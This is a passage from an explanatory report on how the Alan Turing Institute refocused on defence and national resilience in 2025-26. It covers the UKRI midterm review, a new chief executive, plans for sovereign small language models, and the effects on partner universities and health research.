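In October the institute presented a research programme built around "missions", its name for larger projects with a practical goal. The defence mission was to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber-attacks. Besides the tool that tricks malware into revealing itself, researchers were writing standard tests for AI agents that would help human operators map a threatened network and suspend malicious programs. One environmental mission was on forecasting weather and sea ice, and another was on cutting emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. The health mission continued the work on digital hearts. The team had automated the process of building them and tried it on data from more than 55,000 people. A fifth mission developed faster simulations of physical systems. Defence had one of the five missions, but it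 also had three research centres and its own subsidiary.

The institute also confirmed that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects. Most of the decisions came before Kyle's letter, although Computer Weekly attributed them to it. In the annual report, Innes included them in her account of the year to March 2025. In April 2025, the chief scientist said that 22 of 104 projects would go forward, which left 82 to end or leave, close to the final 78. Innes wrote that the choices were "no reflection on the quality of the work".

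The annual report gives only a single total, so it is impossible to tell how much research stopped. The clearest loss was the public policy programme. The trustees had received an independent review of the institute's digital society and policy work during 2024-25, so this work was also under scrutiny before Kyle wrote. The institute planned to replace the programme with a function that would respond to requests.

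The board commissioned Blythe Crawford, who had recently commanded the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise it on how the institute could support the government's ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025) made this advisory role sound like a management appointment. Think Digital Partners reported that his recommendations were due in November. Crawford had blamed the Ministry of Defence's bureaucracy for keeping new equipment from people who needed it, so he probably wanted the institute to do more research and also to think about how the armed forces would use it.

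The next chief executive, George Williamson, also came from national security. He had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which builds specialist technology for national security. HMGCC confirmed on 11 May 2026 that he had left for the institute. His career closely matched what Kyle had asked for. The trustees could have chosen someone else, but with funding under review they had good reason to pick someone the government would trust.

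### The 2026 midterm review

UKRI announced the results of its midterm review on 2 April 2026, shortly before Williamson arrived. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and praised the institute's people and partnerships. It also concluded that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI, and made five recommendations:

- The institute should have a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core".
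- It should strengthen its governance and be more open about how it sets priorities.
- It should bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny.
- It should work more closely with key stakeholders and give them representation on the board.
- It should agree a framework with EPSRC for judging value for money.

Kyle had still promised money for *Turing 2.0*, but the panel went further in its first recommendation and called for the institute to have a single purpose. Only two years earlier, EPSRC's own review had backed all three grand challenges.

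The bigger change was in what the government wanted. UKRI's announcement does not suggest that the health or environmental research had got worse. Alex Chalmers had expected the funder to resist, but UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, endorsed much of what the minister had asked for. UKRI described the review as independent, but the announcement doesn't name the panel's members or describe their evidence, so it is hard to tell whether they found the case for a defence mission persuasive or took the government's priorities as given.

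This matters most for the verdict on strategic alignment. UKRI wanted existing institutions to be "fully aligned to national need". If the government defines that need mainly as security, an institute with a large health programme will do badly on alignment however good its health research is.

The verdict on value for money depends less on politics, since the institute had been running large deficits. But the panel's last recommendation implies that the institute and EPSRC had not yet agreed how to measure value for money. Without an agreed measure, the institute would have struggled to prove the panel wrong or to know how much it had to improve.

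UKRI said it would help Williamson write a plan and a list of "critical success factors" by September 2026, which an independent assessment would then examine. Its senior official for AI, Charlotte Deane, said UKRI was prepared to make "difficult changes" where the national interest required them. UKRI did not directly threaten the core grant, but the announcement and Deane's comment clearly implied that it was at risk.

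The next review was more favourable. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the follow-up assessment that UKRI had promised. The article calls it a midterm review, but UKRI had published its midterm findings almost eight months earlier. If it was the follow-up, the reviewers could have seen only about two months of work under a plan due in September. Their finding is therefore better evidence that the funder accepted the institute's direction than that the new strategy was producing results.

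### From defence to national resilience

By autumn 2026 the institute was talking less about defence and more about national resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and shocks. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarised an October interview in which Williamson told the Guardian that national resilience would now be the institute's main focus, from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. He also doubted claims about AI wiping out humanity and said he had not seen convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote. The institute will presumably leave that subject to the AI Security Institute.

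The Alan Turing Institute's new mission is to "secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI", according to *Chief Technology Officer*, a job advertisement from the institute dated September 2026. The mission statement does not mention defence.

Resilience covers much more than defence, so this wording gives civilian researchers more room than Kyle's letter did. A flood, for example, can shut down a power station just as a cyber-attack can. The annual report had already presented one civilian project, an AI system for air traffic control, as a complement to the mission on critical infrastructure. People who wanted a defence institute could fairly object that researchers can present almost any useful work as resilience.

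The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, an advertisement posted on 23 October 2026, shows which research areas had survived:

| Research area | Autumn 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and national security | Mission on critical infrastructure, plus three centres | Listed |
| Environment | Missions on forecasting and sustainability | Both listed |
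| Health | Mission on digital hearts | Not listed |
| Fundamental research | Mission on physical systems | Listed, with a new theme on language models |
| Digital society and policy | Planned function responding to requests | Not listed |
| Strategic capabilities | Not listed | Listed |

The advertisement has two lists of the institute's research areas, and neither includes health. An institute trying to attract a senior scientist would have little reason to leave out an active health mission, so health had very probably stopped being a priority. Some health research may have continued, because projects with their own funders can outlast a change of strategy. The drug company Roche, for example, paid the institute £1 million in 2024-25 for work on why patients respond differently to treatment. In March 2026 the institute's home page still featured an engineer who had worked on digital hearts,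 along with research on children's rights and on the risks of AI in finance.

Environmental research was easier to fit into the new strategy because the institute could present British weather forecasting as a sovereign capability and a defence against extreme weather. It could have made a similar case for health. Williamson himself named healthcare, defence and infrastructure as areas that now rely on AI.

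The same advertisement calls for the successful candidate to align research with the "Transformative Resilience Goals" but does not explain them. They presumably come from the institute's new strategy. The test of that strategy will be how precise the goals are, because nobody can decide which projects to reject on the basis of "resilience" alone.

### Small models under British control

Williamson's main proposal was for AI that Britain could use without anyone's permission. In June 2026 the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and he said political or commercial pressure could cut off access again. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he told the Guardian. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

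The institute had some evidence that small models could be useful. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project to find out how small a model could be and still reason well about a complicated real task. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to answer health questions from people's symptoms and medical history. The model could run on a laptop, so patients' data would not have to leave the building. To improve its reasoning, the team used "budget forcing", which controls how long a model works on a problem so that it neither stops too early nor adds irrelevant detail.

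According to the annual report, the model performed about as well on this task as the best language models of the time. That is a good result for six weeks' work, but it covers only one narrow task, and the leading models have improved a lot since. A hospital or ministry that lost access to a frontier model would need a separate small model for each important job, and would still have no replacement for the hardest jobs.

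The project used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A British organisation with its own copy of such a model doesn't have to worry about a foreign government switching it off, even if a foreign company made it. The fear of losing access is therefore a better argument for the institute to keep and adapt copies of existing models than to train new ones from scratch.

Williamson's point about inspection is a stronger reason to train models in Britain. Downloading a model's parameters does not reveal what data its makers used or whether they put hidden behaviour into it. The institute also argued in the October advertisement that relying on outside models limits Britain's ability to examine advanced AI closely enough to make it safe. Researchers who have trained their own models would probably be better at testing other people's, even if their own models were much smaller.

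The institute wanted the new scientist to oversee "medium-scale" training from scratch, as well as fine-tuning and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The salary was £96,000 to £115,000. Technology companies pay much more, as the unsigned blog post of July 2025 had warned. People who know how to train language models are among those the companies want most, so the institute may find hiring them harder than deciding what they should build.

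### What changed for the universities

The founding universities had lost their majority on the board in June 2025, shortly before Kyle wrote, when a new appointment gave it as many independent trustees as university nominees. With the chair's casting vote, the independent trustees could have accepted the defence focus even if every university nominee had opposed it.

The universities' influence could fall further. The midterm review called for stakeholders on the board but did not specify who they should be, and some trustees' terms were due to end in 2026. Seats for defence or government bodies would reduce the founders' share of the votes, but the eight later partner universities might gain if the board counted them as stakeholders too. The recommendation on external scientific advice could also help academics, since many of the people qualified to give it work at universities.

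The founding universities as a group were already receiving less grant money from the institute before July 2025, so those with smaller grants could not simply blame the minister. The institute's grants to other organisations rose from £13.7 million in 2023-24 to £14.6 million in 2024-25, but the five founders' total fell from £4.3 million to £3.7 million. Edinburgh and Warwick each received about half as much as the year before, while Oxford's grants rose to £1.5 million. Liverpool, which was not one of the thirteen partners, received slightly more than Cambridge. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, received £477,000, more than Warwick, after getting nothing the year before.

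The institute was also relying less on borrowed staff. Its spending on staff seconded from other employers fell from just under £1 million to £266,000 in 2024-25, while its average number of science and innovation employees, excluding support staff, rose from 117 to 144. The language-model scientist would be a permanent employee, unlike the part-time professors of earlier years.

In-house staff would have more at stake in the institute's success, but they would also make it less of a joint venture in practice. The advertisement mentions work in classified environments "where required", which university researchers without security clearance could not do. The choice of subjects had also narrowed for those who could still take part. C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a guide for Cambridge researchers, lists the "Transformation of Health" as one of the institute's three grand challenges and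 invites researchers at every career stage to get involved. By October 2026 a Cambridge researcher in medical AI would have struggled to find a matching mission.

The institute still cooperated with universities in other areas. In March 2026 it announced on its home page a £610,000 grant it had won with the University of Birmingham. EPSRC had also chosen the institute to set up a national research network on digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems), and by March 2025 had paid about £1 million in advance for it. A network like this gives universities a role even if the institute does more of its main research itself.

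Some of the civilian research that lost its place at the institute moved elsewhere, as Helen Margetts's work on public policy did to the London School of Economics. Other researchers could get public money without going through the institute. In October 2026 UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. Despite the name, UKRI funds these fellowships. The institute had managed the first phase of the scheme with an EPSRC grant, which it had fully spent by March 2025.

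The fellowships show that the government still supported civilian AI research, including research on health. But they fund individuals, and some of the institute's projects needed much more than one good researcher. The digital hearts team was building software and secure systems for patient data while working out how to get regulatory approval. A fellow who wanted to do something similar would need a university or hospital to provide the rest.
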